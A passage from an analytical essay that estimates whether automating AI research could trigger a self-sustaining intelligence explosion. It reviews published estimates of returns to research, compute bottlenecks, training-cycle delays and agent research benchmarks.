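Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the stock of chips have each grown about threefold a year. For the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency they use 6.5, the slope of the ECI against training compute. The condition becomes

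1 × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1,

so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from one to the other had made its research 15% more productive.

To see how close the company might be, they look at the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from the time of the earlier model did not find a clear uplift, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold one. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is

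ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point.

The loop gain is then 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.585, well below 1. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger, though they call the calculation very rough.

The ECI cancels out of this calculation. At 6.5 points per factor of e, 16 points correspond to about 12 times as much effective compute, so the calculation compares a fourfold rise in research effort with a twelvefold rise in effective compute. With a return to research of 1, effort would also have had to rise twelvefold to reach the threshold.

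### How reliable each number is

The 9% is the weakest number because it relies on a self-reported uplift for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. That uplift also measures how much staff get done, whereas the model's input should be the effect on research as a whole. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift with no extra compute speeds up research only 2.1 times, which reduces the 9% to just under 5% and the loop gain to about 0.3.

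An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points brought an uplift of 1.2 and the next eight raised it to 4, each of the last eight added about 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of increase because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They suggest a way to estimate the same number without surveys. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. Older data on the trade-off between training compute and the compute used to run models suggest that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Then

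rise in research effort per ECI point = (0.15 to 0.3) × (share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers).

At a share of 10%, each point adds only 1.5% to 3%. Reaching 15% would take a share of about half even at the upper value, and no share would be enough at the lower value. Companies do not publish this share, but it is probably rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1% or less six months earlier.

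This method gives a much weaker feedback loop than the surveys do. But its figures on the trade-off come from a 2023 study of older models, and it assumes that more copies of a weak model can replace a better one. I don't expect that to hold for the hardest research, so the method probably understates the value of capability.

The return to research is uncertain enough that the conclusion could reverse. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still grows threefold, the return is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the loop gain rises from 0.585 to 1.2, above the 1 needed for the feedback to sustain itself. If AI researchers have recently raised the growth of research effort to fivefold a year, the same tenfold efficiency growth gives a loop gain of only 0.84.

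Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 the best-measured of the three numbers. It depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal gain in training compute would. Gundlach and colleagues found that much algorithmic progress benefits mainly large models, so the assumption may not hold if training compute stops growing.

### Feedback below the threshold

A loop gain below 1 still makes progress faster. Suppose outside inputs, such as new staff and chips, raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%. With a return to research of 1 and a loop gain of 0.585, the better models add another 0.585%, those improvements add 0.34%, and so on. The total is

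1 + 0.585 + 0.585² + … = 1/(1 − 0.585) = 2.4.

In the long run, the loop therefore multiplies the growth that comes from outside inputs by about 2.4. If those inputs alone would raise efficiency by 20% a year, feedback would raise the yearly gain to 55%. This is an illustration from the model, not a measurement of any company.

| Loop gain | Long-run growth from outside inputs is multiplied by |
|---|---|
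| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.585 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

Small differences in the loop gain have large effects near the threshold. A company with a gain of 0.9 would not have self-sustaining acceleration, but it could still progress dramatically as long as it kept adding staff and chips.

The transition could also look like an explosion. In the simple case where λ is 1 and φ is 0, suppose outside inputs alone make efficiency grow threefold a year. If a loop gain of 0.585 suddenly appears, annual growth rises to 6-fold after one year, 10-fold after two and 12-fold after three. It then levels off at 14-fold, so three years of acceleration would not show that the loop could sustain itself.

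If outside inputs stopped growing, the growth rate would fall to 38% of its previous level by the time efficiency had risen another tenfold. Without any feedback, it would fall to 10%.

### Estimates of the return to research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a company whose AI can do all of its research. If the AI software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so the loop gain equals the return to research. Progress accelerates if that return is above 1.

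In one illustration, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers instead of one.

| | Papers needed for successive doublings | AI researchers | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Progress can accelerate even as improvements get harder to find. It accelerates when each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slows when each needs more than twice as many.

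To estimate real returns, Eth and Davidson draw heavily on *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which compares improvements in several kinds of software with the research that went into them.

| Field | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
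| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Chess has the best data and the lowest estimate. For language models, Ho and Whitfill later estimated 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

Eth and Davidson argue that the figures for AI leave out two kinds of progress. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools add to the gains from training algorithms, and new abilities may matter more than doing old tasks with less compute. They think each could double the return, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because these AI researchers would not have the growing supply of hardware for experiments that past researchers had. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they rely more on judgement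 than data, and the final range allows for either fast acceleration or a marked slowdown.

### Simulations of a fully automated company

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after a company automates all its AI research. They keep compute fixed and assume AI research labour grows in proportion to software quality. They pick three values at random for each run.

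| Assumption | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Return to research at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches a ceiling | 10^6 to 10^16 times | about 10^10 times |

They measure the result in years of AI progress at the recent pace, when effective compute grew about tenfold a year.

| Progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
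|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

They also put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up at about 60%, but this is a different event from making three years of progress in one. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. If automation made software research six times as fast and that pace held, the company would reach this mark in a year without further acceleration. They assume a median initial speed-up of eight times, so the table's 60% chance of three years of progress in one depends heavily on that assumption.

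The ceiling limits how long the acceleration lasts. In the simulation, the return to research falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. A return that starts at 1.2 therefore drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings before the ceiling. If software can improve 10^10-fold in total, progress stops accelerating once the software is about 46 times better than at the start.

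Nobody knows how efficient AI training can become. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and then guess at further improvements. In the forum discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them conceded that the true uncertainty is far larger than the range used in the simulation. A wider range would make very large intelligence explosions more likely.

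The results also depend on the assumption that AI researchers can partly make up for a lack of experimental compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if AI researchers can do so only weakly, fixed compute prevents an explosion unless φ is above 1, in which case human researchers alone could have produced one.

### Two conditions instead of one

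In these models, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone forces the company to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and each has its own return that must exceed 1.

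The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading companies 2.4-fold, so

efficiency return = ln 2.5 / ln 2.4, or 1.07 before rounding.

No one has a list of all AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same share of the remaining human work, about 60%. After removing the horizon growth that came from extra training compute and adjusting for how well some tasks can substitute for others, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

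He then varied the inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the limiting factor, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

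The capability return may be lower than 3.45. The Pareto estimate uses only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4. If tasks also can't substitute for each other at all, it falls to about 0.5. A company also couldn't simply hand AI every task shorter than the horizon, because the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate on tasks much tidier than most research.

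His efficiency figure averages four estimates, and gives half the weight to the one based on prices.

| Evidence | Growth per year | Efficiency return if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed science score, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to predict text equally well | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for equal image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
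| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

Without the last row, the average would give a return of about 1.26. But an explosion on fixed compute might have to rely on the kind of improvement in that row, since gains that appear only in larger models require more compute.

### Several kinds of research at once

AI research includes several kinds of work that speed each other up. For example, better training algorithms produce more capable AI researchers, and better inference algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips. In an April 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek derive a general condition for linked sectors like these. Cunningham and colleagues apply that condition to AI.

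Suppose making either sector 1% more efficient raises yearly gains by 0.7% in that sector and 0.4% in the other. Neither sector could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both become 1% more efficient, yearly gains in each rise by 1.1% (0.7% + 0.4%), and the acceleration sustains itself. If the effect on the other sector were 0.2%, the total would be 0.9% and growth would slow.

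When the sectors differ, simple addition no longer works. The general method puts all the elasticities in a matrix, with a row and a column for each sector, and calculates its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops. Acceleration sustains itself if this number is above 1. For two sectors that could not do so alone, the condition is equivalent to

(1 − a)(1 − b) < c × d,

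where a and b are the effects within each sector, and c and d are the effects of each on the other. In the example, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is less than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

An estimate based on training algorithms alone can therefore understate the total feedback, which the revenue loop can also increase. But the link from cheaper inference to better training algorithms seems weak so far. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements at little expense at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that making such agents cheaper to run would currently add little.

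### Can past data reveal the return?

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives the right return only if efficiency grows at a steady rate. The ratio is too high if efficiency growth is slowing, because the present growth of effort will not sustain the current rate of progress, and too low if efficiency growth is accelerating. Erdil and colleagues found that this shortcut probably overstates the return substantially for computer chess. Cunningham and colleagues defend it for AI, arguing that algorithmic progress has historically been smooth. That defence is fair for data from before 2024, but it no longer holds if AI starts to accelerate research.

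The choice of research input matters even more. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading companies, but notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that figure instead would raise his efficiency return from 1.07 to about 4.4. Counting experimental compute as an input would lower it to 0.8. Leading companies rely on published ideas from the whole field, and some of their new employees don't do research, so their staff growth may overstate the growth in relevant effort. On the other hand, leaving out compute credits people with progress that came from compute.

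The data also come from different periods, as Tadepalli acknowledges. He compares staff growth since late 2022 with inference prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and with training data that go back to 2012. Companies could fix this mismatch by publishing efficiency and research inputs for the same years.

A deeper objection is that growing compute may have made the past improvements possible. Each increase in scale gave researchers new problems that were easy to solve, and a company with fixed compute would run out of them. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work with what they have. This is plausible, but we can't tell how productive that search would be from evidence gathered while compute was growing.

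Even an estimate that was correct for the past might not apply by the time AI can do all the research. Eth and Davidson accept that the return must eventually fall to zero, since no algorithm can get unlimited performance from a fixed set of chips. They see no reason to think the limit on performance is only slightly above human ability, because humans are probably just the first species intelligent enough to do science. That is a good argument against an early ceiling, but the return could fall below 1 long before software reaches its limit.

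## Whether computing power and training time hold the loop back

AI systems that do research would need chips to test their ideas, just as human researchers do. Nobody can reliably predict from theory alone whether a new training method will produce a better model, so researchers compare a model trained with the change to one trained without it. Some changes that help a small model don't help a large one, so promising ideas need further tests at larger sizes. A company that automated all its research could have far more ideas than its chips could test, and each new model might still take months to train.

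Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that about 10% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail or wait for one another, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

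The compute used for experiments is separate from the compute that runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli models only the compute that runs the researchers, so his result that acceleration sustains itself in 49% of simulations doesn't account for a shortage of chips for experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

How much a compute shortage would matter depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Thinking and compute are substitutes if AI researchers can work out by reasoning which few experiments are worth running. But if every idea needs its own experiment, the two are complements, and extra researchers mostly wait for compute.

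Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. If experimental compute K and research labour L have equal weights,

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, the same quantity Kwa varied for code and other work. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

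Suppose a company keeps its compute fixed and gets 100 times as many researchers. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98 times its old level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |

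The row for 0.83 matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress only about 30 times. That limit would rule out endless acceleration, but a company that reached it would still make a year's worth of software progress in about 12 days. How high the ceiling is therefore matters more than whether one exists, and it is far higher at an elasticity of 0.83 than at 0.5.

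Fixed compute also weakens the loop when the elasticity is exactly 1. If compute and researchers have equal weight, 1% more researchers raises research effort by only 0.5%. A fully automated company would then need a return to research above 2 instead of 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, the return would have to exceed 3. The central estimate for language models, 1.9, would be too low in both cases.

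### What four companies' choices imply

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of the two for the research they want to do. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company will use four times as much compute per researcher with an elasticity of 2, but only about 1.4 times as much with an elasticity of 0.5.

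One study compared wages, compute prices, staff numbers and research compute across 27 firm-years, each covering one company in one year. It estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models:

number of near-frontier experiments = x × (research compute)/(training compute).

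The factor x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller trials. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. In this version the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs people and experiments in fixed proportions.

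The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. The first price fell, while the second rose faster than wages because the models grew so much. If calculations become half as expensive while the largest models need ten times as many, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. This means they were substituting compute for other inputs if its price fell, but that they probably can't do without it if its price rose.

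Whitfill and Wu also checked whether the result depended on their choice of data.

| Data used | Elasticity, total compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the last row is an exception, because its value of 0.89 for total compute implies complements rather than substitutes. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, since the ceiling at 0.89 would be a few hundred times the old research effort.

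The data on research compute are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, is therefore constant in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that companies spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but nobody knows whether the true ratio stayed constant.

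There is still some reason to prefer the second version. If total compute were the right input, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second version also fits the history better than strong complementarity in total compute would. Compute per researcher rose greatly over the decade. If the elasticity were 0.5, the later additions would have been nearly worthless, yet companies kept buying chips. That makes sense if they needed the chips just to keep running the same number of ever larger experiments.

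Whitfill and Wu treat both versions as possible. They conclude that compute could remain a bottleneck if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, but might not if researchers can learn enough from small ones.

### Testing the question directly

More data of this kind will not easily settle the question, because compute, staff and model size all grew together. A company could learn more by randomly assigning different compute budgets to its teams and comparing the improvements they find. It could also test how many methods developed on small models still help large ones. Testing them at full scale costs as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could afford it. Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run randomised trials.

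Some published tests vary the hardware that AI agents use instead. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on much more powerful chips. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that the agent was held back by its experiment design, not compute. But faster chips can't do much for an agent that chooses poor experiments, so this is weak evidence about whether more compute would help good researchers.

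A better-designed agent, described in *AIRA_2* (2026), did improve consistently as it got more compute. But when its parallel runs could not build on each other's results, it soon did no better with extra chips than with one. Neither test involved experiments anywhere near the size of a leading model.

### Algorithms that need large models

Scale matters for testing improvements, and it can also change how much compute they save. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods and measured how each method's advantage changed with compute. Most methods saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. But switching from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, saved a larger proportion as models grew. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of accuracy,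 and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

They extended these trends to the compute of large models in 2023 and added estimates from other research.

| Change, 2012 to 2023 | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times | Yes |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6 times | No |
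| Total | about 3,360 times | |

The total corresponds to growth of about 2.1 times a year, compared with almost three times a year in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the two changes whose value depends on scale.

Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers were about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 compute levels. By 2023 the advantage had grown to about 350 times, mostly because companies were training larger models. The measured rate of progress also depends on the comparison model. For one series of increasingly large modern transformers, efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

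A company with fixed compute would keep the gains it already has, but those gains would stop growing automatically. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for today's models and would cut the compute needed for models a hundred times larger to a tenth. If the company can't train the larger models, it gets only the halving. It might not even discover the method, because a method that helps only at large scale can look useless or harmful in a small trial.

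The 2.6-fold gain from the other changes works out at about 9% a year, so efficiency would double only every eight years. This is too pessimistic as a forecast because it leaves out better training data and better ways of splitting text into pieces. Gundlach and colleagues cite uncertain estimates of up to a 3-fold gain from the data and about a 1.7-fold gain from the text splitting. Including both would shorten the doubling time to about three years, which is still several times longer than the historical doubling time. Their study also excludes reasoning models and everything since 2023.

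The estimate of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, and they projected from runs that began at around 10^16 calculations to one of about 10^22, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. They also admit that large LSTMs have been tuned less than transformers, so the gap may be narrower than it seems.

The change in the rule for balancing model size against training text supports Cunningham and colleagues' point that researchers looked for large-scale methods because they expected compute to keep growing. The old and new rules perform about equally well at the small sizes from which researchers derived the old one, so only people who planned to train larger models had reason to look for a better rule.

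But growing compute also made this gain easier to find, because larger models exposed the mistake behind it. The mistake was fairly simple to correct, and correcting it increased efficiency 3.7 times.

### How long each turn of the loop takes

Even a company with enough chips has to wait for its models to train. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. The AI researchers can't use an improvement that requires a new model until that model finishes training.

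Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what this waiting does to the feedback. He uses a number R for how much of an extra improvement comes back after one development cycle, allowing for the fact that the remaining problems are harder. Above 1, improvements grow from one cycle to the next, so R has a threshold closely related to the one in Cunningham and colleagues' model. If a cycle takes time τ, then however fast the research becomes,

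growth rate of the extra improvement ≤ ln R/τ.

If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, a small extra gain passes through the loop twice a year and can grow to at most 1.44 times its original size. With a three-month cycle, the maximum is about 2.1 times. If R were 2, the maximum would be 4 times with a six-month cycle and 16 times with a three-month cycle. More researchers or faster experiments can bring a company closer to the maximum, but only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback can raise it.

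The delay does not affect every improvement. Better instructions, better tools and faster software for running a model can help as soon as they are ready, and a company can research the next model while the current one is training. But τ covers the whole time until an improvement makes research more productive, so it includes testing and introducing the new model as well as training it.

When each experiment depends on the last, time can limit research more than computing power does. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent spent about ten weeks on roughly 150 jobs that used 2,400 chip-hours in total, equivalent to running fewer than one and a half chips continuously.

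### Smaller trials

Experiments on smaller models take less time and compute. If trials at a thousandth of full size are informative, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size run.

Small trials help less than they might seem to, because companies already use them. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a constant x speeds up research but does not change the condition for an explosion. To keep the loop going on fixed compute, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small trials.

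Small trials may reveal more than their size suggests. Gundlach and colleagues compared models of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and detected that the advantage of transformers grew with model size, though they already knew which method would win.

Results from small trials can fail to hold for larger models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI derived a rule for balancing model size and training text from trials, some of which were too small, and the rule gave the wrong balance for larger models until others corrected it in 2022. Improvements also interfere with each other. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains they had measured separately, they got a 21.7-fold gain, but the same changes together brought only a 7.9-fold gain. A company that relies on small, separate trials will therefore still need some large ones to check the combination.

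### Better choice of experiments

If AI chooses more informative experiments, it can make more progress with the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight research problems, such as selecting training data. Each model had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

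The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). On average, it would have needed about 17 hours to get as far as they did in 40. For the leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is the best available evidence that thinking can replace experimental compute, but the recent acceleration depends on the measure used. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored the compute used, the models' results relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models' speed in reaching expert results is improving much faster than their ability to surpass them. The problems also gave quick feedback and fitted on one chip, and choosing well among experiments that each take weeks on thousands of chips may be a different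 skill.

Even the full 2.3 multiplier would not make research 2.3 times as fast. If it works like extra compute in Greenblatt's formula, where compute has an exponent of 0.45, research would be about 1.45 times as fast. The multiplier also measures time saved on the same chip, not a reduction in the number of chips needed.

AI agents do worse when they have several chips to manage. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on research questions, in most cases with four simulated chips that replayed the results of real training runs. The models spent only 52% of the chip time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work, and they left the chips idle for the other 26%. In one case, Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine methods of training a language model. It ran all 50 available trials to the end and answered correctly after 19 hours, although eight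 of the methods had visibly failed within their first half hour. A careful engineer could have finished in four hours.

Asking the agents to hurry or to keep every chip busy did not solve the problem. Making them plan first and using ordinary software to stop runs that were no longer needed removed more than 80% of the extra time across five models. Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks where simple fixes didn't remove the waste, so 52% is not an estimate for AI research in general.

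Savings of this kind are also limited. An agent that raises its useful chip time from 52% to 100% gets 1.9 times as much done, but it can make that gain only once. People waste compute as well. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a company's chip cluster, in which successful training jobs spent an average of 62% of their time running after they had come within 0.1% of their best result. Stopping there would have let the same chips run 2.6 times as many of these jobs, if people had known when each job reached that point. These savings could speed up research considerably for a while, but after that, further gains could come only from choosing better experiments.

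### Cheaper and shorter training runs

Eth and Davidson argue in their report for Forethought that better algorithms can shorten both experiments and training runs. Suppose a company's training run takes four months, and its researchers then make training four times as efficient. The company can use the whole gain to train a model with four times the effective compute in another four months, or it can split the gain, doubling effective compute and finishing in two months. If it keeps splitting fourfold gains this way, successive runs take four months, two months, one month and so on.

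This is arithmetically possible, but the researchers have to find each fourfold gain in half the time they had for the last one. The company also gives up some capability each time it chooses a shorter run, and competition pushes companies to train the strongest model they can with their compute.

The same choice limits the number of experiments. If better algorithms make a near-frontier model more capable instead of reducing the compute it needs, each experiment at that size takes as much compute as before, so, as Whitfill and Wu point out, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Small experiments do need less compute to reach a given result, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, efficiency improves most slowly at small scale. A company could run more experiments by keeping its test models at a fixed level of capability, but it would then be learning about models that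 fall further and further behind its best one.

### Improving existing models

A company can avoid much of the delay by continuing to train a model it already has. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's emphasis on this further training at a time when market pressure made a longer run unattractive. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the original model. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training, so this approach reduces time by less than it reduces compute, but it could still cut training from months to weeks.

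Further training of an existing model is the most firmly established way to shorten the cycle, since companies have already released strong models made this way. But it does little to relieve the shortage of compute for experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included. It also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after learning how to scale up the further training. If that is the usual pattern, a company can repeat the loop quickly several times with each large model, then has to wait for the next one.

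## Which parts of AI research AI can take over

A company with plenty of chips would still need human researchers if AI couldn't do every step of a research project. Those steps include choosing a question, designing an experiment that could answer it, writing and running the code, judging whether the result means anything, and deciding what to try next. In 2026, AI agents could write and run most of the code by themselves. They were much less reliable at the other steps, except on problems where software could score each attempt quickly.

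### Two whole projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on complete research projects. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how language models take on personas and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data in tables differ from the data a model is used to. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credit for renting chips, and full internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

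Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The sample is tiny, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But a second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. The graders also found fairly basic flaws, such as conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

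### Choosing a question

In nearly all the evidence so far, people chose the research question. Kirgis and colleagues got theirs from the human authors. In a safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

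In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) handed over more of this step to AI, though the choice of projects still relied on human experts. Their agents generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers. The researchers narrowed these down to four and, before committing, asked the source papers' authors whether the ideas were good and feasible. Three of the four projects failed. The other produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The agents used models from 2025, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems.

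Anthropic argues that this gap may matter less than it seems, because breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a good reason not to judge AI by whether it can produce breakthrough ideas. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents started with good questions and still failed, because they made poor choices on the ordinary decisions that every project requires.

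### Designing a trial

The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents mostly tested these hypotheses on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped an idea as soon as a weak test went against it. Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, so it ended up with the least interesting one. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

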